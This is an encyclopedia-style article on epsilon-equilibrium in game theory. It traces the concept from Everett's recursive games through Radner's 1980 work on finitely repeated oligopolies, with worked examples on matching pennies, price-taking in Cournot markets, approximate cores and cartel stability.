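# Epsilon-equilibrium in games with many players: Radner's oligopolies, nonatomic games and the move from exact to approximate equilibrium

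## What an epsilon-equilibrium is and where the idea came from

An epsilon-equilibrium (ε-equilibrium) is a concept from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which one person's best choice depends on what others choose. It is a set of strategies, one for each player, from which no player can gain more than a small amount ε by changing only their own strategy. When ε is zero, it is a Nash equilibrium, the central concept of the field. Economists use epsilon-equilibria mainly to study markets with many sellers and games that the same players repeat many times. Computer scientists use them because exact equilibria can be very hard to find. Many texts credit the concept to a 1980 paper by the economist Roy Radner, but it is at least 25 years older.

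### Exact equilibrium in matching pennies

In *A Tutorial on the Proof of the Existence of Nash Equilibria*, Jiang and Leyton-Brown define a finite game in normal form by its players, the actions available to each, and the payoff each player receives from every combination of actions. Such a game is static, meaning that everyone chooses once, without seeing what the others choose.

In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The matcher wins a penny from the other player if the sides agree and loses a penny if they differ. The matcher's payoff comes first in each cell:

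| | Other player shows heads | Other player shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Matcher shows heads | 1, −1 | −1, 1 |
| Matcher shows tails | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

A best reply is a strategy that earns a player as much as possible against what the others are doing. The matcher's best reply is to show the same side as the other player, whose best reply is to show the opposite side. So in each of the four outcomes one player would do better by switching, and no pair of definite actions (pure strategies) is a Nash equilibrium.

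The game does have an equilibrium in mixed strategies, which are lotteries over actions. If both players toss a fair coin, neither can gain by changing, because each expects zero whatever they do. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved in 1950 that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise. Some people find this unsatisfying because it is odd to imagine, say, a petrol station drawing its price from a lottery. Much of the interest in ε-equilibrium comes from people who want equilibria in pure strategies.

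### Tolerating a gain of ε

Let σ be a list of strategies, one per player, and let uᵢ(σ) be player i's expected payoff. Write uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) for what player i would get by switching to the strategy τᵢ while everyone else stays put. Then σ is an ε-equilibrium if, for every player i and every alternative τᵢ,

uᵢ(σ) ≥ uᵢ(τᵢ, σ₋ᵢ) − ε.

Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson (2003) use this form in *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria*. Checking pure alternatives is enough, because a lottery's expected payoff is an average of its actions' payoffs and so cannot exceed the highest of them.

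Suppose the matcher's coin is bent and lands heads 60 per cent of the time, while the other player's coin is fair. Both expect zero. The matcher cannot improve on that against a fair coin, but the other player could always show tails, winning 60 times in 100 and losing 40, for an expected payoff of 0.2. The pair of strategies is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium, and 0.2 is the smallest ε for which this holds. If both coins land heads 60 per cent of the time, they agree with probability 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52, so the matcher expects 0.04 and the other player −0.04. Always showing heads would bring the matcher 0.2, a gain of 0.16. Always showing tails would bring the other player 0.2, a gain of 0.24. This is a 0.24-equilibrium, because ε must be at least as large as the bigger of the two gains.

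In pure strategies, however, the loser in any cell of matching pennies can gain 2 by switching, which turns −1 into 1. As Pradelski and Tarbush (2025) point out in *On the existence of pure epsilon-equilibria*, the game therefore has no pure ε-equilibrium when ε is below 2. When ε is 2 or more, every outcome is a pure ε-equilibrium, so the concept gives no prediction.

We can also read ε as the analyst's error instead of the player's. Suppose a model gets every payoff right to within η, and the real players are in an exact Nash equilibrium of the real game. The model can overstate the gain from a deviation by at most 2η, because it can be off by η on the player's current payoff and by another η on the payoff from deviating. The real equilibrium is therefore a 2η-equilibrium of the model. For this reason, Mailath and colleagues recommend ε-equilibrium to an analyst who is unsure of the payoffs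 and does not want to miss any equilibrium of the real game.

### The size of ε and the rival definitions

The number ε is measured in units of payoff. The players with one bent coin are in a 0.2-equilibrium if they count in pennies and a 0.002-equilibrium if they count in dollars, though their behaviour is the same. Theorists therefore usually rescale payoffs to lie between 0 and 1 before calling an ε small. *A Robust Characterization of Nash Equilibrium* (2023) restricts its theorem on ε-equilibrium to games with normalised payoffs because a fixed ε can become too strict to be useful when payoffs are unbounded.

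Scaling can also make a fixed ε too lenient, and in games with many players it often does. If a market's total profit stays fixed while the number of sellers grows, each seller's profit eventually falls below any fixed ε, so any behaviour that avoids losses counts as an ε-equilibrium. Repetition raises a similar problem, because a tolerance of 0.01 on the average payoff per period is a tolerance of 10 on the total over a thousand periods, which may exceed the entire gain from cheating once. The strength of a result that holds "for every ε, in a large enough game" therefore depends on the units in which payoffs are measured.

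The basic inequality limits only a player's average loss, so a player can still occasionally use a bad action. An action that is worse than the best one by 1, used one time in a hundred, lowers the average payoff by only 0.01. A stricter variant, the *well-supported* ε-equilibrium, requires every action that a player uses with positive probability to be within ε of the best. When the matcher uses the bent coin and the opponent uses the fair one, the opponent gets −0.2 from heads and 0.2 from tails. The opponent's average is 0, which is 0.2 below the best, but heads is 0.4 below it. The pair is therefore a 0.2-equilibrium but is well supported only at 0.4. Every well-supported ε-equilibrium is an ε-equilibrium, but not every ε-equilibrium is well supported.

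The other variant, (ε, δ)-equilibrium, loosens the definition, since in a game with ten thousand players it may be unreasonable to require every one to be close to a best reply. All but a fraction δ of the players must be within ε of their best reply, and the rest may make mistakes of any size.

Authors use these names differently, which can mislead readers. Chen, Wu and Xu (2025), in *The equilibrium properties of direct strategy profiles in games with many players*, define an "ε-Nash equilibrium" as a profile in which at least a share 1 − ε of the players are within ε of their best reply. This is an (ε, ε)-equilibrium. With ten thousand players and ε = 0.01, a profile can meet this definition however far a hundred of the players are from their best replies.

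Their opening example also satisfies the stricter definition. Drivers choose between a narrow road, where the travel time is twice the share of drivers on it, and a wide road, where the travel time equals the share. With a continuum of drivers, a third would take the narrow road and both trips would last 2/3. Now suppose there are n drivers, and each takes the narrow road with probability 1/3. Each driver adds 1/n to the share on the road they join, which adds 2/n to the travel time on the narrow road and 1/n on the wide one. The expected times are (2n + 4)/(3n) on the narrow road and (2n + 1)/(3n) on the wide one. A driver who always took the wide road instead of randomizing would save 1/(3n) on average, so the profile is a 1/(3n)-equilibrium for every driver. With a hundred drivers the saving is 1/300, on a trip that lasts about 2/3. The expected times on the two roads differ by 1/n, so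 the profile is well supported only for epsilon of at least 1/n.

### Everett's penny game

Hugh Everett III, the physicist better known for the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, also worked on game theory. His *Recursive Games* (1955) was discussed at a Princeton conference that year and appeared in print in 1957. A recursive game moves between positions. At each position, two players choose actions simultaneously, and their choices, sometimes along with chance, determine the next position. Some positions end the game with a payoff. If play never reaches one of those, the payoff is zero.

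Everett's example is a variant of matching pennies. One player hides a penny, heads or tails up, and the other guesses which.

| | Penny is heads up | Penny is tails up |
|---|---|---|
| Guess "heads" | guesser wins the penny, game ends | nobody wins, game ends |
| Guess "tails" | play another round | guesser wins the penny, game ends |

A guesser who says "tails" cannot lose that round. But if the guesser always says "tails", the hider can always hide heads, and the game goes on forever with a payoff of zero. Suppose instead that the guesser says "heads" with a small probability ε in every round. If the hider always hides heads, the guesser eventually says "heads" and wins, after 1/ε rounds on average. If the hider ever hides tails, the game ends in that round at the latest, and the guesser wins that round with probability 1 − ε. Whatever the hider does, the guesser therefore wins the game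 with probability at least 1 − ε.

No strategy guarantees the guesser a win. If the guesser never says "heads" with positive probability, the hider wins by always hiding heads. Otherwise, there is a first round in which the guesser says "heads" with some probability p above zero. The hider can then hide heads until that round and tails in it, so the guesser wins nothing with probability p. The guesser can therefore secure any amount below 1 but not 1 itself.

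The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium. In a Nash equilibrium the guesser's payoff would be at least 1 − ε for every positive ε, since the guesser can always guarantee that much, and so it would be exactly 1. But against any strategy of the guesser, the hider has a reply that pushes the payoff below 1, and would gain by using it. An ε-equilibrium, however, is easy to find. If the guesser says "heads" with probability ε each round and the hider plays any strategy, the guesser's payoff is at least 1 − ε. It could never exceed 1, so the guesser can gain at most ε by switching strategies. The hider loses at most 1 and would lose at least 1 − ε with any other strategy, so the hider can also gain at most ε.

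The trouble comes from a jump in the guesser's payoff at ε = 0. Against a hider who always hides heads, the payoff is 1 for every positive ε and 0 when ε is zero. Nash's existence theorem does not apply, because the game may go on forever and so has infinitely many strategies.

Asadi, Brice and Henzinger (2026), in *Beyond Optimality*, analyse a game with the same structure, in which one player hides behind a rock and wants to run home while the other holds a single snowball. Their analysis shows that the hider in the penny game has a single fixed strategy against which the guesser can approach 1 but never reach it. They call such strategies hyperoptimal. The hider puts the penny tails up with probability 1/4 in the first round, 1/8 in the second, 1/16 in the third, and so on. A guesser who ever says "heads" with positive probability then runs a positive risk of losing. A guesser who never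 says "heads" will, with probability of about 0.578, face heads forever and win nothing.

Everett's general theorem is that every recursive game has a value, a payoff that one player can guarantee and the other can hold them to, up to an arbitrarily small error. Strategies that do this are called "ε-optimal". Orkin's *Recursive matrix games* (1972) tightened the definition of the games and gave a new proof, with ε-optimal strategies for both players that choose moves with the same probabilities whenever play returns to the same position. In the subclass of recursive games where one player tries to reach a target, that player may have only ε-optimal strategies while the opponent has an exactly optimal one (*The complexity of solving reachability games using value and strategy iteration*, 2010).

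### Tijs, Radner and the question of priority

*On the Existence of General Equilibrium in Finite Games* (2012) credits Everett with introducing ε-Nash equilibrium. That seems right for the idea but slightly overstated for the definition, because Everett's theorem is about two players with strictly opposed interests and strategies that come within ε of a value. ε-equilibrium is a short step from there. If both players use ε-optimal strategies, the payoff lies within ε of the value and no deviation can take a player more than ε past the value, so neither can gain more than 2ε by deviating.

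With more than two players, or with interests that only partly conflict, there is no single value to approximate, and existence becomes a separate problem. Allowing approximate equilibria does not guarantee that one exists. Suppose two players each name a whole number, and the player with the larger number wins 1 from the other. Whatever mixed strategy the opponent uses, a player can name a number so large that the opponent almost never reaches it, and so get an expected payoff very close to 1. The two payoffs sum to zero, so at least one player expects zero or less and could gain nearly 1 by switching. The game therefore has no ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, even in mixed strategies.

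*Nash Equilibria for Noncooperative n-Person Games in Normal Form* (1981), by the Dutch game theorist Stef Tijs, gives theorems on the existence of ε-equilibria in games with very large strategy spaces and possibly unbounded payoffs. The simplest argument for a result of this type uses a finite game. Suppose each player has a finite list of strategies, and every strategy off the list has a stand-in on it that gives the player a payoff within ε of the original's, whatever the others do. If the players may use only their lists, the game is finite, so by Nash's theorem it has an exact mixed equilibrium. This is an ε-equilibrium of the full game, because any deviation yields at most ε more than its stand-in, and switching to the stand-in gains nothing. The argument does not apply to the number-naming game, because no finite list of numbers can stand in for all the rest.

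*Existence Theorems of Nash Equilibria for Non-cooperative N-Person Games* (Tan, Yu and Yuan, 1995) later generalised Tijs's result. Existence is harder to guarantee in pure strategies. *On the Existence of Equilibria in Discontinuous Games* (Carmona, 2003) constructs games with fairly well-behaved payoffs that have no pure ε-equilibrium when ε is small enough.

Radner's paper, *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* (1980), belongs to a different line of work. It studies a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and total output sets the price, repeated for a known, finite number of periods. In the opening words of his summary, Radner calls this "a game of a finite number of repetitions". The paper is often mistakenly described as being about static games with many players, probably because one of its main results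 concerns industries with many firms, where all ε-equilibria lie close to perfect competition. But the firms in that result are still playing a repeated game, and the result depends on how many of them there are relative to the number of periods.

According to Mailath and colleagues, Radner defined a *perfect* ε-equilibrium for games that unfold over time. In it, every player is within ε of the best possible payoff after every history of play, with the gain from a later deviation measured from the start of the game. Radner's *Monitoring Cooperative Agreements in a Repeated Principal-Agent Relationship* (1981) used approximate equilibrium again, for an employer and an agent who deal with each other a fixed number of times. The plain inequality for a static game was not new in 1980. Tijs was already publishing on such games, and Tijs and Vrieze's *Perturbation theory for games in normal form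 and stochastic games* came out that year.

Later authors have nevertheless tended to cite Radner for the general concept. *Local Distributed Algorithms for Selfish Agents* (2016), for example, cites him for what it describes as the standard notion. Others have started afresh. In *On ε-equilibrium point in a noncooperative n-person game* (1991), Tanaka and Yokoyama still write of introducing the ε-equilibrium point for games in strategic form. Several people seem to have reached the idea separately because the step from zero to ε is such a natural one, but it was Radner who persuaded economists that the step mattered.

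### Why give up exactness

Some games, such as Everett's, have no exact equilibrium, and the same is true of some ordinary economic models. Dixon's *Approximate Bertrand Equilibria in a Replicated Industry* (1987) studies firms that set prices in a static market. If their costs rise at an increasing rate, the market has no exact equilibrium in pure strategies, however many firms it contains. Yet for any positive ε it has an ε-equilibrium once the industry is large enough, at least under one of the two usual assumptions about which customers a low-priced seller turns away. Pradelski and Tarbush find a similar contrast in games with payoffs drawn independently at random. As the number of players grows, the probability that a pure Nash equilibrium exists approaches about 63 per cent, while for every positive ε the probability that a pure ε-equilibrium exists approaches 100 per cent. In other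 cases an exact equilibrium exists but doesn't match that of the limit game, the idealised game that larger and larger games approach. For example, the one-third lottery on the two roads is an exact equilibrium for a continuum of drivers but only an approximate one for a hundred.

A separate argument for ε-equilibrium is that people may not bother to pursue a tiny gain. Dixon interprets ε as the lump-sum cost of deciding on and making a price change. If repricing would earn a firm three dollars more but cost five, the firm is better off leaving its price alone. An old objection is that payoffs should include everything the player cares about, so a player who passes up a gain has simply been assigned the wrong payoffs. The objection is reasonable, but it mostly changes the interpretation of ε, which then measures what the model has left out. Dixon prefers ε to an explicit model of the costs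 because the results then also apply to firms that simply optimise imperfectly.

The remaining reason is that exact equilibria can be hard to compute. In games with three or more players, the probabilities in an exact equilibrium can be irrational, so a computer working with ordinary fractions cannot write them down. Even with two players, computer scientists have strong evidence that no fast method finds exact equilibria in general. Players who have to work out their own strategies face the same difficulty.

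## Why one firm's gain from deviating shrinks as a market grows

In 1838 Antoine Augustin Cournot published the model that is still standard for a market with few sellers. A fixed number of firms make the same good, each chooses how much to produce, and the price adjusts until buyers take the total output. This is a static game, and Cournot's solution is its Nash equilibrium.

The textbook theory of perfect competition makes the simpler assumption that every firm takes the price as given. A price-taking firm ignores its own effect on the price and expands until one more unit would cost as much to make as it sells for. In a market with finitely many firms this is a mistake, because a firm that cuts its output pushes the price up a little. Vienneau (2013), in *Perfect Competition Is The Same As Monopoly If You Do The Math*, concludes that price-taking managers can only be approximately maximising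 profit. How much profit the mistake loses depends on the number of firms and, less obviously, on their costs.

### Cournot's game with n firms

Let n firms produce outputs q₁, …, qₙ, and let the price be

p = 1 − (q₁ + … + qₙ)/n.

The price depends on average output, so if the number of firms doubles and each produces as much as before, the price doesn't change. In effect, the number of customers grows in proportion to the number of firms. Economists call this way of enlarging a market replication. Shapley and Shubik (1963), in *Concepts and Theories of Pure Competition*, use it for a market with n sellers and n price-taking buyers.

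Suppose first that production costs nothing. A firm that makes slightly more earns p on each extra unit, but every extra unit also lowers the price by 1/n on all the units the firm already sells. The two effects balance when p = qᵢ/n. Since this holds for every firm, all of them produce the same output q, and 1 − q = q/n gives

q = n/(n + 1), p = 1/(n + 1), profit per firm = n/(n + 1)².

A single firm produces 1/2 and charges 1/2, which is the monopoly outcome. Ten firms produce 0.91 each and the price is 0.09. As the number of firms n grows, each firm's output tends to 1 and the price tends to zero, which is the competitive outcome because an extra unit costs nothing to make.

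Shapley and Shubik prove this convergence for a more general market. When one of n sellers changes the amount offered, the average offer changes by only 1/n as much, so the seller's influence on the price shrinks toward zero as n grows. The proof assumes that buyers' purchases respond smoothly to the price, which Shapley and Shubik describe as essential.

### What a price-taking firm gives up

One way to justify price-taking is to show that exact equilibria approach the competitive outcome as the market grows. Another is to suppose that all firms take the price as given and ask how much any one of them could gain by deviating. If no firm could gain more than ε, price-taking is an ε-equilibrium.

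Without costs, price-taking firms produce 1 each and the price is zero. If one firm produces q instead, the price rises to (1 − q)/n and the firm earns q(1 − q)/n. Its best choice is q = 1/2, which raises its profit from zero to 1/(4n).

Now let an output of q cost q²/2, so that one more unit costs about q. Price-taking firms set q = p, and since p = 1 − q when they all produce the same amount, both equal 1/2. Each firm earns 1/4 − 1/8 = 1/8. If one firm switches to q, the price becomes 1/2 + (1/2 − q)/n and its profit is

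q/2 + q(1/2 − q)/n − q²/2.

The firm's profit is largest at q = (n + 1)/(2(n + 2)), slightly below 1/2, where it equals (n + 1)²/(8n(n + 2)). The gain over 1/8 is 1/(8n(n + 2)).

| Number of firms | Gain without costs | As a share of Cournot profit | Gain with cost q²/2 | As a share of the profit of 1/8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 30% | 0.00104 | 0.83% |
| 100 | 0.0025 | 25.5% | 0.0000123 | 0.01% |

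With ten times as many firms, the gain from deviating is ten times smaller without costs and about 85 times smaller with rising costs. A firm without costs can halve its output and lose nothing, because the units it gives up were selling for a price of zero. A firm with rising costs loses profit when it cuts output, because every unit except the last sells for more than it costs to make. It therefore trims its output by only 1/(2(n + 2)), and the price hardly moves.

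When marginal cost is constant, a firm's gain from deviating from price-taking shrinks to zero as the market grows, so for any positive ε price-taking is an ε-equilibrium once the market is large enough. But the profit each firm would earn in the Cournot equilibrium shrinks just as fast, and the gain never falls below a quarter of it. A firm earning nothing is unlikely to overlook a deviation worth a quarter of the Cournot profit, whether there are ten firms or ten thousand. When marginal cost rises with output, the gain becomes small both in absolute terms and relative to profit. It is therefore usually better to judge whether a gain is small by comparing it with the profit at stake than with a fixed number.

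The same point holds if the market grows differently. Suppose demand stays fixed as firms enter, so that the price is 1 minus total output. Without costs, this is the replication game with every output and profit divided by n. The gain from deviating from price-taking falls to only 1/(4n²), but its ratio to the Cournot profit does not change. Radner's 1980 paper treats both cases.

### Large exchange economies

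The example has one good and identical firms. Postlewaite and Roberts (1976), in *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior in Large Exchange Economies*, ask the same question about an economy in which consumers trade many goods. Each consumer announces a demand schedule, which lists how much they would buy or sell at each set of prices, and prices then clear the markets given the announcements. A price-taker announces their true demand, but this is generally not the best reply to the others' announcements, since a consumer who understates their demand may get a lower price.

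Postlewaite and Roberts show that the most any one consumer can gain from such manipulation goes to zero as the number of consumers grows, if the economy either grows by replication or approaches a limit economy at which equilibrium prices depend continuously on who is trading and what they want. The reason is easiest to see in the second case. One consumer among N changes average demand by an amount of order 1/N, so by continuity prices change only slightly. The manipulator then trades at almost the prices that would have held anyway, and at given prices no consumer can do better than to state their true demand.

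Where continuity fails, a single trader can move the price in a market of any size. Watt (2022), in *Strong Monotonicity and Perturbation-Proofness of Exchange Economies*, gives an example with N units for sale and N buyers. All but one buyer want a single unit and will pay up to 1 for it. The remaining buyer wants 2 − p units at price p. If everyone is truthful, the price is 1 and the remaining buyer gets one unit, which is worth 1.5, for a surplus of 0.5. If that buyer instead pretends to want one unit and to value it at almost nothing, the market clears only at a price close to zero. The buyer still gets one unit, and the surplus rises to nearly 1.5, however large N is.

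This happens because the others together want exactly N − 1 units at any price below 1. Their demand does not respond to the price, so the price depends only on demand for the last unit. In the limit economy, average supply equals average demand at every price from 0 to 1, and a tiny shift in demand moves the equilibrium price to 0 or 1.

The 1976 theorem does not give the rate at which the gain shrinks, which matters for a market of, say, fifty traders. Watt gives a condition under which one trader's effect on prices falls in proportion to 1/N. With a single good, the condition is that demand responds to price at no less than some fixed minimum rate. For markets that grow by replication, the condition is both necessary and sufficient. For example, if each of N buyers wants one unit and their valuations are independent draws from a uniform distribution between 0 and 1, one buyer can move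 the price only within the gap between two neighbouring valuations of the others, which averages 1/N. The same reasoning underlies results on truthful bidding in large auctions.

The argument is weaker when a firm can move prices by revealing private information as well as through the quantity it sells. *On Price-Taking Behavior in Asymmetric Information Economies* considers producers who know something that other traders do not. When such a producer acts in the market, other traders learn part of what it knows, and prices move in response. If there are few informed producers, a market equilibrium that reveals everything gives them a reason to misrepresent what they know. Replication helps here too, because each producer's information then adds less to what the others already reveal.

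The argument so far concerns whether price-taking is close to a best reply, not which exact equilibria the announcement game has. According to *Limit properties of equilibrium allocations of Walrasian strategic games* (1990), a finite economy in which everyone manipulates their announced demand has a large set of exact equilibria, so exactness alone predicts rather little. Under smoothness conditions, however, the true competitive allocations of a sufficiently large economy are nearly proof against manipulation. Jackson and Manelli's *Approximate Competitive Equilibria in Large Economies* (1994) makes a weaker assumption than equilibrium, namely that nobody announces a demand that another announcement would dominate, given their beliefs about the others. With enough traders and some restrictions on those beliefs, the outcome is nearly competitive.

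Postlewaite and Roberts had a discussion paper, *The Incentives for Price-Taking Behavior In Large Economies*, by December 1973, more than six years before Radner's article. The idea that price-taking is nearly optimal in a large market was therefore circulating well before economists began to cite Radner for ε-equilibrium. It did not displace the other justifications for price-taking, and Johansen argued in *Price-Taking Behavior* (1977) that the justifications complement one another.

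### When whole groups can deviate

An ε-equilibrium limits what one player can gain by deviating alone. Cooperative game theory studies players who can make binding agreements, so it considers groups that break away and trade only among themselves. The core is the set of ways of dividing the gains from trade that no group can improve on by breaking away. Shapley and Shubik's 1963 memorandum reports that the core shrinks towards the competitive outcome as a market grows. In a large market, unrestricted bargaining therefore leads to nearly the same outcome as price-taking.

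Often, though, the core is empty. In one of their examples, any two of three players can secure 3 units between them, but all three together can also secure only 3. However they divide it, some pair gets less than 3 and would do better alone. The ε-core allows for small losses by including every division that no group can improve on by more than ε per member. In this game an equal split gives each player 1, while a pair could have 1.5 each, so the split is in the ε-core when ε is at least 0.5. Any other division requires a larger ε.

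With many players the tolerance can be much smaller. Suppose each job pays 1 and takes exactly two people, and an odd number n of people are available. One person is always left over, so the group earns (n − 1)/2. The core is empty because stability would require every pair to receive at least 1, for a total of at least n/2, which is more than the group earns. An equal split gives each person 1/2 − 1/(2n), and people who break away can earn at most 1/2 each, so the equal split is in the ε-core for ε = 1/(2n), or about 0.005 with 101 people.

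The answer depends on how the gain is measured, much as it did for Cournot's firms. If ε limits a group's total gain instead of the gain per member, a group of all but one of the n people can gain (n − 1)/(2n) in total, which approaches 1/2 as n grows. No other division lowers that figure. *On Quasi-cores, the Shapley Value and the Semivalues* credits Shapley and Shubik with two kinds of approximate core, or quasi-core, and calls the per-member kind the weak ε-core.

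Shapley and Shubik introduced quasi-cores in *Quasi-Cores in a Monetary Economy with Nonconvex Preferences* (1966). Economists usually assume convex preferences, meaning that a mixture of two bundles a person likes equally is at least as good as either. Someone who would be happy with a flat in either of two cities but has no use for half of each violates this assumption. Without convexity, a competitive equilibrium may not exist and the core may be empty. Shapley and Shubik show that with enough traders there is still an outcome that no coalition can profitably upset. *Approximate Cores of Large Games* (Wooders and Zame, 1984) extends the result from markets to large games in general, under mild conditions. For exchange economies with money, *Large Games Fair and Stable Outcomes* adds that prices can approximately support the outcomes in the ε-core, which links the ε-core to competitive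 equilibrium.

### Firms that set prices

In Cournot's model, nobody chooses the price. The economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that perfect competition has the same problem, since everyone takes the price as given and nothing explains how it reaches its equilibrium value. Dixon solves this by having firms set their own prices, which raises the question of whether an equilibrium exists.

When each extra unit costs a firm more to produce than the last, the only candidate for an exact equilibrium in pure strategies is for every firm to charge the competitive price and produce until its last unit costs as much as it sells for. But if one firm raises its price slightly, it loses only sales that were earning almost nothing, and it collects the higher price on everything it still sells. The increase is therefore profitable, so the candidate is not an equilibrium.

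The cost example above shows why, as Dixon's existence theorem states, an ε-equilibrium nevertheless appears once the industry is large enough. With n firms, total demand at price p is n(1 − p), the competitive price is 1/2 and each firm sells 1/2. If one firm charges more, the others sell (n − 1)/2 units between them and the dearer firm faces what remains:

n(1 − p) − (n − 1)/2 = 1/2 − n(p − 1/2).

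The firm loses all its customers once its price exceeds the competitive price by 1/(2n). In a large industry its demand is almost perfectly elastic, meaning that a tiny price rise drives away nearly all its customers. The deviating Cournot firm faced the same demand, so the best deviation again gains 1/(8n(n + 2)).

The calculation assumes that the cheaper firms divide their limited supply among all the customers, so that each customer is left wanting only a little more. Under the other usual assumption, first come, first served, some customers get all they want from the cheaper firms and the rest get nothing. In the example, a fraction 1/n of the customers go unserved. Together they demand 1 − p, whatever n is, and the higher-priced firm is their only seller. Its best price is 2/3, which raises its profit from 1/8 to 1/6. The gain of 1/24 is a third of its original profit and does not shrink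 as the industry grows.

Dixon therefore claims the existence theorem only for the sharing rule. In this example, however, an ε-equilibrium also exists under first come, first served. The competitive price itself fails, but a slightly higher price does not. Suppose all the firms charge 1/2 + 1/(4n − 2). The other n − 1 firms are then willing to supply the entire market, so a firm that raises its price further sells nothing. A firm that undercuts can sell all it wants but gains only 1/(2(2n − 1)²), about 0.0014 with ten firms.

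A second theorem of Dixon's covers both rules. If ε is small enough and the industry large enough, then in any ε-equilibrium in which every firm sells something, all prices are close to the competitive price. They need not be identical, which Dixon regards as an advantage because shops in markets that most people would call competitive rarely all charge the same. The theorem requires every firm to sell something because, with constant costs, two firms charging the competitive price can serve everyone, and a third can then set a price far above theirs without losing anything, since it would earn zero anyway.

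Two alternatives keep equilibrium exact. One lets firms draw their prices at random. *Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly in Large Markets* (Allen and Hellwig, 1986) finds that when firms have limited capacity, these random prices converge to the competitive price as the number of firms increases, though firms still charge monopoly prices with a small and vanishing probability. Dixon finds random pricing implausible here because a firm can change its price after seeing the draw, and would often want to. The other alternative restricts prices to whole pennies, which can make undercutting unprofitable and so restore exact equilibria in pure strategies. *Integer Pricing and Bertrand-Edgeworth Oligopoly with Strictly Convex Costs* (Dixon, 1993) describes these equilibria and gives an example in which the highest equilibrium price is arbitrarily far from the competitive one.

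### The 1980 symposium

By the end of the 1970s several economists were trying to derive perfect competition from games in which firms make no binding agreements. The *Journal of Economic Theory* devoted its whole April 1980 issue to a symposium on the subject, introduced by Andreu Mas-Colell's *Noncooperative approaches to the theory of perfect competition* (1980). Radner's article on oligopolies with long but finite lives came directly after the introduction. Academic Press reprinted the issue as a book under the same title (Mas-Colell, 1982).

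The contributors weakened different parts of the standard model. Radner let firms settle for slightly less than the best reply. Green, in *Noncooperative Price Taking in Large Dynamic Markets*, looked at what firms can observe. George Stigler had described collusion that survives because firms watch for signs of cheating and punish it. Green showed that in a market with many firms, no single firm is visible enough for this to work unless information is extraordinarily precise. According to the 1982 volume's summary, other papers dealt with market games, in which trade follows explicit rules, and with a "no-surplus" condition that characterises perfect competition. Roughly, the condition holds when the rest of the economy would be no worse off if any one participant left.

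Radner studied collusion, which can survive in his model only because the firms meet repeatedly. In a static game, a tolerance for small losses does little to support it. If the earlier firms with cost q²/2 form a cartel to maximise joint profit, each produces 1/3, the price is 2/3 and each earns 1/6. A firm that breaks the agreement can gain (n − 1)²/(18n(n + 2)), which is 0.038 with ten firms and 0.053 with a hundred. As the market grows, the gain rises towards 1/18, a third of what the firm earns inside the cartel. Adding firms therefore moves the cartel further from equilibrium, whereas it brings price-taking closer.

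## Radner's repeated oligopoly: small tolerated losses and long-lived cartels

Firms that compete repeatedly can punish a breach of a cartel agreement by raising their own output, and the fear of losing the cartel's profits may keep them from cheating. This threat works only while there are future profits to lose, so if the firms know which period will be their last, standard theory implies that the cartel never forms.

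### Why a known last period undoes a cartel

The n firms in the previous section's Cournot market without costs, where the price is 1 minus average output, now play the game T times. They all know T, and after each period they see what every firm produced.

In the last period, T, the firms have no future profits to protect, so each plays a best reply to the others. The only outputs that are best replies to one another are those of the static Cournot equilibrium, n/(n + 1) each. In period T − 1 the firms know that Cournot outputs will follow whatever they do now. Nobody can punish a breach or reward restraint, so they produce Cournot outputs in that period too. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to every earlier period, however long the game is. It requires the static game to have only one equilibrium, since firms with two to choose from could agree to finish with the better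 one if everybody cooperates.

A textbook chapter, *Reputation and Repeated Games*, applies the argument to a chain store that meets a new local competitor in each of 20 markets. The store has nothing to gain from fighting the last entrant, and everyone knows it, so it has nothing to gain from fighting the one before either, and so on back to the first. Economists call this the chainstore paradox, after Reinhard Selten's 1978 article, since fighting the early entrants might seem a good way to scare off the later ones.

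### Radner's two results

Radner kept the finite lifetime and the public record of outputs, but no longer required each firm's strategy to be exactly optimal. As Vienneau summarises the model, a strategy is a list of T rules, one for each period, that set the firm's output according to everything all the firms have produced so far. Nobody can enforce an agreement. A firm cares about its average profit over the T periods, and ε is the shortfall in that average that it will tolerate. Radner had been thinking for some time about firms that satisfice, meaning that they take an acceptable option instead of searching for the best one. Radner's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015) lists a 1975 article called "Satisficing".

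The summary of *Collusive behavior in noncooperative epsilon-equilibria of oligopolies with long but finite lives* gives two results. If the industry's lifetime is long compared with the number of firms, there are ε-equilibria in which a cartel lasts arbitrarily long. If the number of firms is large compared with the lifetime, every ε-equilibrium is close to perfect competition.

The market without costs shows where both come from, though the numbers here are illustrative and not Radner's. Suppose the firms use *trigger strategies*. Each firm produces the cartel output of 1/2 through some period k, as long as every firm has done so until then. After period k, or after any breach, each produces the Cournot output for good.

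In the cartel the price is 1/2 and every firm earns 1/4 per period. If one firm breaks ranks while the others stay at 1/2, its best output is (n + 1)/4, which earns it (n + 1)²/(16n). The breach therefore gains

(n + 1)²/(16n) − 1/4 = (n − 1)²/(16n)

in that period. Afterwards the firm earns only the Cournot profit, and so loses (n − 1)²/(4(n + 1)²) for every period that the cartel still had to run. With ten firms the gain is 0.506 and the loss is 0.167 per remaining period. A firm that waits until the last cartel period keeps the full 0.506. If it breaks ranks one period earlier it nets 0.339, two periods earlier 0.172, and three periods earlier only 0.004. Any earlier breach costs it money. The last cartel period is the most tempting because a breach then forfeits nothing.

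Spread over the industry's lifetime, the largest possible gain is (n − 1)²/(16n) divided by T. The trigger strategies are therefore an ε-equilibrium whenever

T ≥ (n − 1)²/(16nε).

The result no longer depends on the date k, so a lifetime long enough to support a cartel for one period can also support one that lasts to the end. The table uses ε = 0.01, which is 4 per cent of a firm's cartel profit.

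| Number of firms | Cartel profit per period | Profit in the period of a breach | Gain from the breach | Lifetime needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.281 | 0.031 | 4 periods |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.756 | 0.506 | 51 periods |
| 100 | 0.25 | 6.376 | 6.126 | 613 periods |

In a large industry this comes to about six periods per firm. If demand stays fixed as firms enter, the lifetimes do not change as long as ε remains 4 per cent of the cartel profit, because every profit in the table shrinks by the same factor.

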